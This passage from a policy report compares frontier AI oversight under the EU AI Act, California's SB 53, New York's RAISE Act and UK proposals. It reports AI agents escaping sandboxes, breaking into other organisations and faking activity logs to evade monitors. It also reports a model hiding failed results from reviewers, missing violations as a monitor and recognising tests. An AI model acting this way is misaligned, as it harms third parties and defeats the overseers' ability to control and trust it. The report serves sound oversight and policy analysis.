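The Commission has at least three possible replies. First, under Article 2(8), the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". An agent that breaks into a real company's database is acting in the real world, though the Act's definition seems to be written for planned trials, not accidents. Second, some of Anthropic's incidents involved models it had already released, and the exemption is much weaker for those. Third, people familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count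 as a failure of risk assessment. The breach would then lie in how the company judged the danger of its model, and where the model was running would matter less.

The answer will affect far more than these two cases. If the exemption covers everything a company does with an unreleased model, the AI Office has little authority over the most powerful models, which companies increasingly use internally for months. That reading would also undercut the claim in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

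### Who checks the regulator

The AI Office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency. The Commission wants Washington's support for a global agreement on AI, so it has diplomatic reasons to go easy on American companies. If the investigation stalls, outsiders will want to know whether the evidence was weak, the Office was short of staff, or officials wanted to avoid angering the White House.

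Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) can put written questions to the Commission, call commissioners to hearings and set up a committee of inquiry. The Commission can also let selected members read confidential papers under an agreement between the two institutions. Parliament's strongest sanction is to dismiss the entire Commission by a two-thirds vote, which it is unlikely to do over one model report. Like MPs in London, MEPs usually exert influence through questions and publicity.

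Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, has complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a corporate blog post", according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the attack under the Act. Both could be true if the notice came after the post. An MEP could check this by asking for the date of the notice, which is not a trade secret, and could then work out whether OpenAI met the code's five-day deadline.

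A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the Commission can respond with an evaluation. The Commission says the panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October. But the Commission does not have to act on an alert, Article 90 does not require anyone to publish one, and the panel's members have signed confidentiality declarations. If the Commission ignored a warning, the public might never hear about it. One member, Alessandro Abate, is also the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, so he would have a role on both sides of such a disagreement.

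Anyone living in the EU can request Commission documents under a 2001 regulation. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. In competition cases, the EU's courts let the Commission presume that the whole file is confidential without going through each document, and it would probably argue for the same treatment of its files on AI developers. An applicant who is refused can go to court or to the European Ombudsman, who can only recommend release. In May 2025 the General Court ruled for a New York Times journalist who had asked for Ursula von der Leyen's text messages with the head of Pfizer, finding that the Commission had not credibly explained why it did not have them. The ruling came three years after the request, which is longer than most AI models stay in use.

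The courts protect companies much better than they protect the public. A developer can challenge a decision against it, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. If the Commission does nothing, a citizen or campaign group will rarely have the right to sue. The AI Office's new complaint tools also favour insiders. A developer's employees can report it, as can businesses that build on its model, but the tool for the general public covers AI systems, such as chatbots, rather than the models behind them. The Office keeps all these reports confidential.

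The European Court of Auditors could fill part of the gap, much as the National Audit Office could in Britain. It has a right to the Commission's papers and could check how many model reports the AI Office had read, how long that took and how often the AI Office followed up. The Act provides for a review of the AI Office by August 2028, but the Commission will conduct it.

### Complaints from both sides

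In an open letter to EU leaders in November, three campaign groups, two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell objected that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. According to Uuk, they wanted the EU to build the capacity to check claims about test results and computing power, and to use all its powers, up to and including fines and removal from the market.

The Commission can point to Article 92, which gives it this power to verify, but it may lack the staff to use it. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 staff when enforcement began, about a third the size of AISI's technical staff. The Office can hire outside experts, but it must consider whether they have worked for an AI company in the previous year, as many of the best have.

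Companies and their lawyers complain of the opposite problem. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* warned that the code's detailed instructions on audits and compliance might conflict with the way companies already work, and that its criteria for reporting serious incidents were unclear. The first objection is weaker for the largest developers, which already write safety frameworks and test reports and chose to sign the code. The complaint about incident reporting is fair, as the German wiki case showed. The Commission could publish worked examples of what companies must report, based on real notices with the names removed.

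## California and New York: published safety frameworks, confidential filings

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish how they manage severe risks, and can fine them if they do not follow what they published. New York's version takes effect a year later. Neither law lets officials withdraw a dangerous model from sale, as the EU's AI Office can, and neither state tests models itself.

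### Which companies California's law covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. That is ten times the EU's threshold. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

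Most of the duties, and all of the fines, apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer must still report serious incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine if it doesn't.

The law addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

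### What companies must publish

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from models its own staff use. The company sets its own thresholds. It must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

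Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It can include all of this in the model's system card.

### What only the state sees

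The Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates disaster response, receives two kinds of document. One is a summary of any assessments large developers make of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. Developers send these summaries every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that they choose. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish the assessments, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but late amendments made them confidential. The public therefore sees least about unreleased models, which are often a company's strongest.

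The Office also receives reports of "critical safety incidents", within 15 days of the developer discovering one. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. An incident is critical if it fits one of four descriptions:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
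- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not during a test designed to provoke such deception.

Incident reports, internal-use assessments and whistleblowers' reports are all exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after "strongly" considering the risks to secrecy and security. The law does not include internal-use assessments among the documents they may share, so legislators have no clear way to obtain them.

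From 1 January 2027, the Office must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. If no incident has met the definition, the first total will be zero, and legislators will not know whether the models operated safely or the threshold was too high.

### How the redaction rule works

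A developer may redact the documents it publishes under SB 53 only where this is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must keep the removed material for five years, but it does not have to send the full version to anyone.

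Suppose a large developer releases a model on 1 March 2027. Outside testers got past the model's biological weapons filter in 12 of 200 attempts, using an attack that also works on competitors' models. The company's draft report gives the number and describes the attack, but the company cuts the description before publishing.

A reader would see the figure of 12 in 200, followed by a note that the company had removed a description of the attack to protect public safety. The company would have to keep the missing passage until about March 2032. A public records request would fail because no state office has a copy, and SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services the power to demand one. The Attorney General could subpoena the passage in an investigation, and a legislative committee with subpoena power could try. A judge in a lawsuit could also order the company to produce it, probably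 on the condition that it stay confidential.

This redaction seems justified. If the company also removed the number and called it a trade secret, its case would be much weaker, because a failure rate does not show how a filter works. Readers would at least know that a result was missing and could complain to the Attorney General, who could seek a fine.

But the company has an easier way to hide the number. SB 53 requires only a summary of the results, so the company could truthfully write that the filter "worked in most attempts" and mention neither the number nor the attack. It would have redacted nothing, so it would not have to note or justify the omission, and the five-year rule would not apply. METR found the same gap in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

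The rule also covers only what a developer publishes to comply with the law. METR published the November report on Anthropic's research speed, so Anthropic apparently had no duty under SB 53 to justify each cut it made to the report.

### Whistleblower protections

California does not inspect models, so it needs employees to report what companies leave out. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to deal with the problem, but the law does not list journalists.

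Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who files a report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that whistleblowing contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have punished the employee anyway.

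The weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments removed contractors, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the narrowed eligibility. An ordinary engineer who reports a breach of SB 53 is still protected by California's general whistleblower law. However, that law mainly protects reports of lawbreaking, so the engineer would have less protection when reporting something dangerous but legal. Such cases could easily arise because SB 53 lets companies choose their own safety thresholds.

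### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She thought the original bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

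The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definitions, its redaction rule and most of its publication duties. It differs mainly in supervision and deadlines.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Office that receives filings | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
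| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a finding, or from a reasonable belief, that an incident has occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| First anonymised report due | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Its own whistleblower rules | Yes | No |

In both states, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. New York's reporting deadline is shorter, and it is also better drafted because a company cannot delay the report until its investigation finishes. But New York uses California's definition of an incident, so its deadline will apply to equally few events.

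New York's office has more power than California's. It can write rules, and the Act suggests that these could require companies to send it their frameworks or more information after an incident. Large developers must file a statement of ownership and contacts before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and must pay the office's costs. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file, and must publish a list of the large developers that have filed. SB 53 does not require such a list.

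The office may also pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies. Keshav Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sharing them securely with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. Illinois might want them, as it has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

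New York's amendments removed two stronger checks. The earlier text required developers to show state officials their unredacted safety protocols and to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In the hypothetical case of the biological weapons filter, routine access would have helped officials much more than a right to subpoena, because an Attorney General needs some reason to start an investigation.

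### Whether federal action has displaced the state laws

Federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI, but Congress has not overridden either state's law, and no court appears to have suspended either. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed a plan to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). The National Law Review noted that President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation the next month, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

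The next threat is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft by members of Congress that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

SB 53 also defers to the federal government in two less obvious ways. First, California can accept an equally strict or stricter federal reporting scheme in place of its own, and a company that used that scheme might send nothing to the state. New York would still require a copy. Second, the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If CAISI's testing agreements count as contracts and contain secrecy terms, a company might cite them to justify not publishing something. The full agreements are not public, so outsiders cannot tell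 whether this could happen.

### California's first year

SB 53 does not require anyone to count the frameworks companies publish or the passages they redact, and there seems to be no public count of either. At a hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

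The hearing was about OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face in July. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The only description that could still apply was the one about deceiving the developer.

California's law excludes tests designed to provoke deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says this exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Mission Local reports that METR found the agents also faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer's monitors. The state could still reasonably have decided that this did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.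 But the law's drafters probably did not expect it to be so hard to say whether a company must report that hundreds of agents broke into another company.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits of the leading companies. Without such a requirement, OpenAI could set the terms when it let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had fixed the problem. They could study only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregularities in May. Wiener had reason to defend his own bill and was running for Congress at the time, but the limits on the investigation support his point about audits.

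OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company asked California in August to add rules to SB 53.

The clearest alleged breach of SB 53 involves OpenAI. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in September that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models. If the group is right, OpenAI may have failed to follow its own framework, which SB 53 makes punishable even if nobody has been harmed. California does not appear to have fined any company under the law.

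The state has instead used older powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He wanted more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

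In mid-November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

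The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not the penalty section of SB 53. These laws may suit Bonta better because they let a judge order OpenAI to change its conduct, while SB 53's enforcement section provides only for fines. The suit therefore shows that a state can act against a developer, but it provides little evidence about whether SB 53 works.

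### The problem of checking what companies write

SB 53 contains no systematic way to verify compliance, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected soon after it passed. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, expected enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law's first year has largely proved it right. Bonta's investigation of the agents' attack came after the victim had detected it and both companies had made it public, and California might still not know about it if the victim had noticed nothing.

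A false filing could go undetected in the same way. If a developer told the Office of Emergency Services that its internal models posed little risk, the Office could not test the models. It could compare the filing with earlier ones and with the developer's framework, but the developer would have written those too. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) lists the lack of mandatory audits and the lack of a dedicated regulator among the law's main gaps.

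The fines are also small. The maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, which would have been 0.05%.

### Why the published promises are still useful

The best argument for these laws is that they let outsiders check a company's conduct against its published safety framework. The Midas Project could make its complaint against OpenAI using only the company's promise and the documents published with the new models, without access to the models or to private files. British MPs who asked about Grok had nothing comparable, because AISI's requests to developers are private.

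The laws also make it harder to abandon a promise quietly. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if they approached certain dangers. Under SB 53, a large developer can still do this, but it must publish and justify any material change to its framework.

A ban on false or misleading safety statements is most useful when companies have to discuss safety. California requires large developers to make statements about ten subjects and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with their own frameworks. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. That defence would probably protect Anthropic's public claim that AI had not yet doubled the company's research speed,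 even though Anthropic was less certain in its private report.

Companies may respond by promising less in their frameworks. A framework full of phrases such as "where appropriate" is hard to breach, so a careful lawyer will prefer it to one with firm deadlines. New York's Act, unlike California's, requires companies to describe their methods "in detail", and the state's new office could use its rulemaking power to insist on that detail.

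Supporters see the laws as a first step. In *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment led by Scott Singer, the writers argue that SB 53 produces evidence that governments need before they can write better rules. They also want California to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it hears about serious incidents. Their case would be stronger if the first year had produced more evidence that the public could see. (One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.)

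On 7 December, California legislator Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, wrote that it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that lawmakers want to station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. These auditors could check a company's filings against its records, which no California official now does routinely. However, the Great American AI Act could block some of the new requirements before they take effect if Congress passes it as drafted.

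## The House of Commons proposals of November 2026

Britain has no law like California's, which makes developers publish safety frameworks, or the EU's, which lets officials demand access to a model. On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which called for new powers over frontier AI. The committee, which Liam Byrne chairs, has seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. In October it had heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who left over safety concerns, and then from four developers, AISI and senior officials.

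### Ten gaps

The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

1. no definition of acceptable harms and risks;
2. no legal power of access to models;
3. no independent verification of developers' safety claims;
4. too little control over how companies train, contain and use models before release;
5. no requirement for evidence of safety before release;
6. no mandatory incident reporting;
7. no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment;
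8. too few safeguards for irreversible releases, such as open-weight models;
9. inadequate liability and redress;
10. too little protection for whistleblowers.

It thought closing them might take five approaches at once: targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It asked the government for a strategy explaining how old and new laws would fit together.

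Six of the gaps directly concern secret testing. The committee wrote in its summary that decisions about risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", but it did not assign the new powers to a specific body in that summary. The last column of this table therefore lists bodies that could hold the powers, not the committee's choices.

| Gap | What a company would have to do if a law closed it | Who could hold the power |
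|---|---|---|
| Access | Hand over a model for testing | AISI or a regulator |
| Independent verification | Open its tests and records to an outside checker | AISI, a nonprofit such as METR, or an approved firm |
| Evidence before release | Show that the remaining risk is acceptable | A regulator or a minister |
| Incident reporting | Notify an authority by a deadline | AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) or a regulator |
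| Power to stop deployment | Restrict or withdraw a model | A regulator or a minister |
| Whistleblowers | Let staff report dangers without punishing them | A body that receives reports, with tribunals to hear claims |

### Access, verification and evidence before release

A British law giving AISI a right of access would need to define that access. If it merely required a company to "provide access", the company could comply by giving AISI an account on its public chatbot. AISI often needs a version without safeguards, and it needs the model early enough for the company to fix the problems AISI finds. The EU's rules list the model's weights, its source code and the same access as the company's own staff. A British law would need similar detail and a minimum period of access before launch. It would also have to specify whether the right covers models that a company uses internally and may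 never sell.

Testers examine a model, whereas verifiers check what its developer has claimed about it. To check a claim that a developer's monitoring catches nearly all misbehaviour by its agents, for example, a verifier needs the logs and the failed experiments as much as the model. AISI or private firms could do this work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service then certify the firms that meet them. A similar list of certified firms could supply verifiers for frontier developers. How well this worked would depend largely on who chose and paid the verifiers.

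The requirement for safety evidence would change the present system most, because it would shift the burden of proof to the company. AISI currently looks for faults, and the company may release the model whatever AISI finds. Under the requirement, the company would have to make a case for release, and somebody would have to decide whether the case was good enough.

It is hard to say how strict that person could be. AISI's directors told the Prime Minister that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will always behave as its developers want, so a law that demanded proof of safety would block every frontier model. A useful law would require less than proof but more than a reasonable-looking document, since accepting any such document would block no models. Nobody can judge whether a risk is acceptable until the government defines what it will accept, which is the first gap on the committee's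 list.

### Incidents, withdrawal and whistleblowers

A British duty to report incidents would face the same problems of timing and definition as the EU's and California's. Its drafters would also have to decide whether it covers foreign incidents. When OpenAI's agent entered the Australian Medicare portal, nobody in Britain was a victim, but AISI would have had good reason to want the details before it next tested an OpenAI model. A duty that applied only to developers would not have covered AISI's own incident in July, because AISI was running the agents involved itself.

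The power to stop deployment would work best against a model that a company hosts on its own computers, because the company could cut off British customers within hours. An order against an open-weight model would come too late once people had copied the model, which is presumably why the committee treated irreversible release as a separate gap.

Such an order would also do little about models a company has not yet released. AISI's most recent warning concerns companies that use AI to build better AI, which they can do for months before any customer sees the result. The committee also listed internal use separately. Ministers would find internal use the hardest gap to close, because most of this work happens in California.

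New British protections for AI whistleblowers would add to the Employment Rights Act 1996, which protects workers who report a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to someone's health or safety. Workers can report to their employer or to a "prescribed person" on an official list, usually a regulator. Since Britain has no frontier AI regulator, an engineer worried about an unreleased model has no obvious body to choose. A new law could name one and could cover dangers that break no existing rule. Protecting the many employees who work abroad would be much harder, though the law could at least give them a body to report to.

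### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

Eleven days after the committee's report, AISI's directors sent the Prime Minister the warning he read to MPs the next day. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) argued that AI systems could take over more of AI development and speed it up while people became less able to monitor them.

They supported this with figures from the companies. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter, OpenAI reported that for each day worked, a researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents, up from half a day at the start of the year. Without human help, the agents complete nearly half of the research tasks that last several hours. According to Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026), Anthropic reported that AI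 led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The letter also drew on METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

AISI had its own evidence too. Faisal reports that when AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model hid failed results from reviewers. AISI also had the model review transcripts that contained known safety violations. The model missed the violations in 19% of the transcripts, and in 51% when it could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. These results matter because companies rely on AI to monitor other AI. ai-monitor reports that about 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform, far too many for people to follow.

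GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a legal right to run tests would not be enough to establish how it normally behaves. Testers would also need records of what it does in ordinary use, which is an argument for combining the committee's proposals on access and verification.

The directors were much less sure where this would lead, and called it highly uncertain whether AI development would reach recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter, describes a possible feedback loop in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI. But people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and the primer acknowledges that progress could slow instead. The letter is strong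 evidence that companies have handed a great deal of work to AI, but weaker evidence that oversight will fail.

It also shows how much the government depends on developers for information. The figures on research agents came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which could have chosen not to produce them.

### Four principles, and no promise of a law

Burnham gave the Liaison Committee four principles on 30 November, which the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records:

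- **Control.** AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- **Transparency.** Developers should be open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents rapidly.
- **Independent verification.** Independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks, perhaps from inside the companies.
- **AI for good.** Governments and developers should maximise the benefits and keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

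Byrne told Burnham that the four principles echoed much of the committee's report. The second and third match its proposals on incident reporting and verification. But Burnham was describing what he wanted other governments to agree to, and none of the principles gives an official the right to inspect a model or stop its release. The first comes closest, but it describes people intervening when a system misbehaves, and those people could be the developer's own staff.

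The Prime Minister's Office said that Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and that AISI would publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Budget had set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement offered companies AISI's help with independent evaluation and asked them to be transparent, but it did not include a law requiring either.

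Ministers used to go further:

| Date | What ministers said about legislation |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Asked about mandatory testing before release, Clark answered that the government "will bring forward AI legislation" |
| April 2026 | Narayan answered a question about compulsory safety assessments by saying that almost all AI should be regulated "at the point of use" |
| September 2026 | Narayan told Byrne that the government was considering the full range of interventions |
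| 30 November 2026 | Burnham called for an international agreement and promised to pass a cybersecurity bill |

Regulating AI "at the point of use" means that a medical regulator deals with AI in medicine, a financial regulator with AI in banking, and so on. In May, Narayan defended this approach in the Commons and pointed to new powers to bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content. The approach is a sensible way to handle a faulty diagnostic tool, but it does not help with a model that breaks out of a test, because nobody is then using the model in medicine, banking or any other regulated field.

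The government has not promised a frontier AI bill in response to the committee, and does not appear to have replied formally as of early December 2026. Governments normally have two months to answer a select committee, so a reply is due around 18 January 2027.

The measure closest to becoming law is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It will require serious cyberattacks on essential services, such as health, energy and water, to be reported within 24 hours, and will extend cybersecurity rules to data centres and managed IT providers. These duties fall mainly on the organisation that suffers an attack. If a developer's agent entered a hospital's records during a test, the hospital would have to report it but might never notice. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered did not notice. The developer would know but might have no duty to tell anyone. The government's October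 promise to look at reporting by AI companies could close this gap if it leads to an amendment.

### The dispute over legal powers

The committee acknowledged one of the main objections to its proposals, which is that American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction build most of the leading models. British officials cannot require a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou to hand over a model's weights.

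Parliament can still attach conditions to doing business in Britain. The Online Safety Act 2023 applies to foreign websites with British users, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine them. In 2025 it fined the American forum 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests for information. 4chan refused to pay and sued Ofcom in an American court. A large AI company would have more to lose by defying a regulator, because it has British staff and corporate customers, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But it could also keep its newest model out of Britain. Meta withheld a model from the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation, and Britain is a smaller market that would be easier to leave.

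None of this would work against a Chinese developer that has no business in Britain and releases a model anyone can download. For such models, the committee is relying on international agreement, and it has called for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention in 2027.

A second worry is that compulsion could make developers less willing to cooperate with AISI. They now give it help that a law could not easily describe, including engineers' time, early warning of new models and candid explanations of how safeguards work. A company under a legal order might respond through its lawyers and hand over only what the order listed.

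The events of September weaken this objection. The White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI, which regained access only after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. AISI had done nothing to lose the companies' goodwill. With a legal power, AISI could also keep its voluntary agreements and issue an order only when a company refused, much as the EU's AI Office made formal demands about the summer's incidents only after it found the companies' voluntary answers insufficient. Companies might still become more guarded as soon as the power existed, but there is little evidence yet on whether they would.

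The third objection is about AISI. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn it into an independent regulator that can set and enforce safety standards. This would give the power to the body that has the expertise. But a regulator also needs inspectors, lawyers and fair procedures for appeals, and AISI has built its reputation on research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri do not discuss this proposal, but they warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff. Engineers who now explain a weakness to AISI might also say less if AISI could fine their employer. Britain separates these roles in aviation, where one body investigates accidents without assigning blame and another enforces the rules.

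AISI would also have a conflict of interest as a regulator. It lost control of agents in its own tests this summer, and it would have to be strict with companies about mistakes it had made itself.

The better model is probably the one Parliament chose for telecoms after the Huawei affair. Under the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, the NCSC provides technical advice and Ofcom enforces the operators' duties. Similarly, AISI could have the legal right to test models, while a separate regulator decided what to do about the results. This division is consistent with the committee's view that government should decide which risks to accept, informed by research institutions. Britain would have to find or create a regulator with enough expertise to question AISI's advice. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found in September that no single body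 coordinates the regulation of AI.

It is less clear whether that regulator or a minister should have the final power to stop a model. A minister answers to Parliament, which fits the committee's principle. But a minister who is seeking investment from an AI company, or a trade deal with Washington, has reasons to hesitate that are unrelated to the model.

### What MPs would learn

A legal right to test models would not by itself let MPs find out what AISI had tested. If Parliament passed the access power, xAI handed over its next version of Grok, and an MP asked whether AISI had examined it, Narayan could give the same answer he gave in February. The commercial and security sensitivities he cited would be the same whether xAI had provided the model voluntarily or because the law required it.

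The power would still remove the fear that naming a model would cost AISI its access, which was probably ministers' most important unspoken reason for silence. And if AISI failed to test a dangerous model, the minister could not blame the company for withholding it. If MPs learned of the failure, they could hold the minister responsible.

A badly drafted AI bill could make it harder than it is today to obtain the names of tested models, if it copied a restriction found in other laws. Acts that let regulators demand information often forbid them to disclose it. The Communications Act 2003, for example, makes it a criminal offence for Ofcom to release certain information about businesses without permission. The Freedom of Information Act exempts anything that another Act forbids an authority to disclose, with no public-interest test.

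The committee wanted government to be accountable to Parliament for decisions about risk, yet none of the ten gaps it listed concerns what Parliament is told. Similarly, Burnham's principle of transparency obliges developers to inform governments and the public, but does not oblige ministers to inform MPs.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was more direct in May 2024, when it asked the government to name developers that did not submit their models for testing, in a report announced in wired-gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. It also asked whether AISI had requested changes to improve safety, according to *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. More than two years later, ministers still decline to say which models AISI has tested, and the department's annual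 report did not give the number of changes AISI had requested.

A new law could turn those requests into a duty. Whoever held the access power would report to Parliament every year on:

- how many models it had asked for and received, and any refusals;
- how many serious weaknesses it had found;
- how many fixes it had requested, and how many it had retested and confirmed;
- the name of every model tested, once six months had passed since its release.

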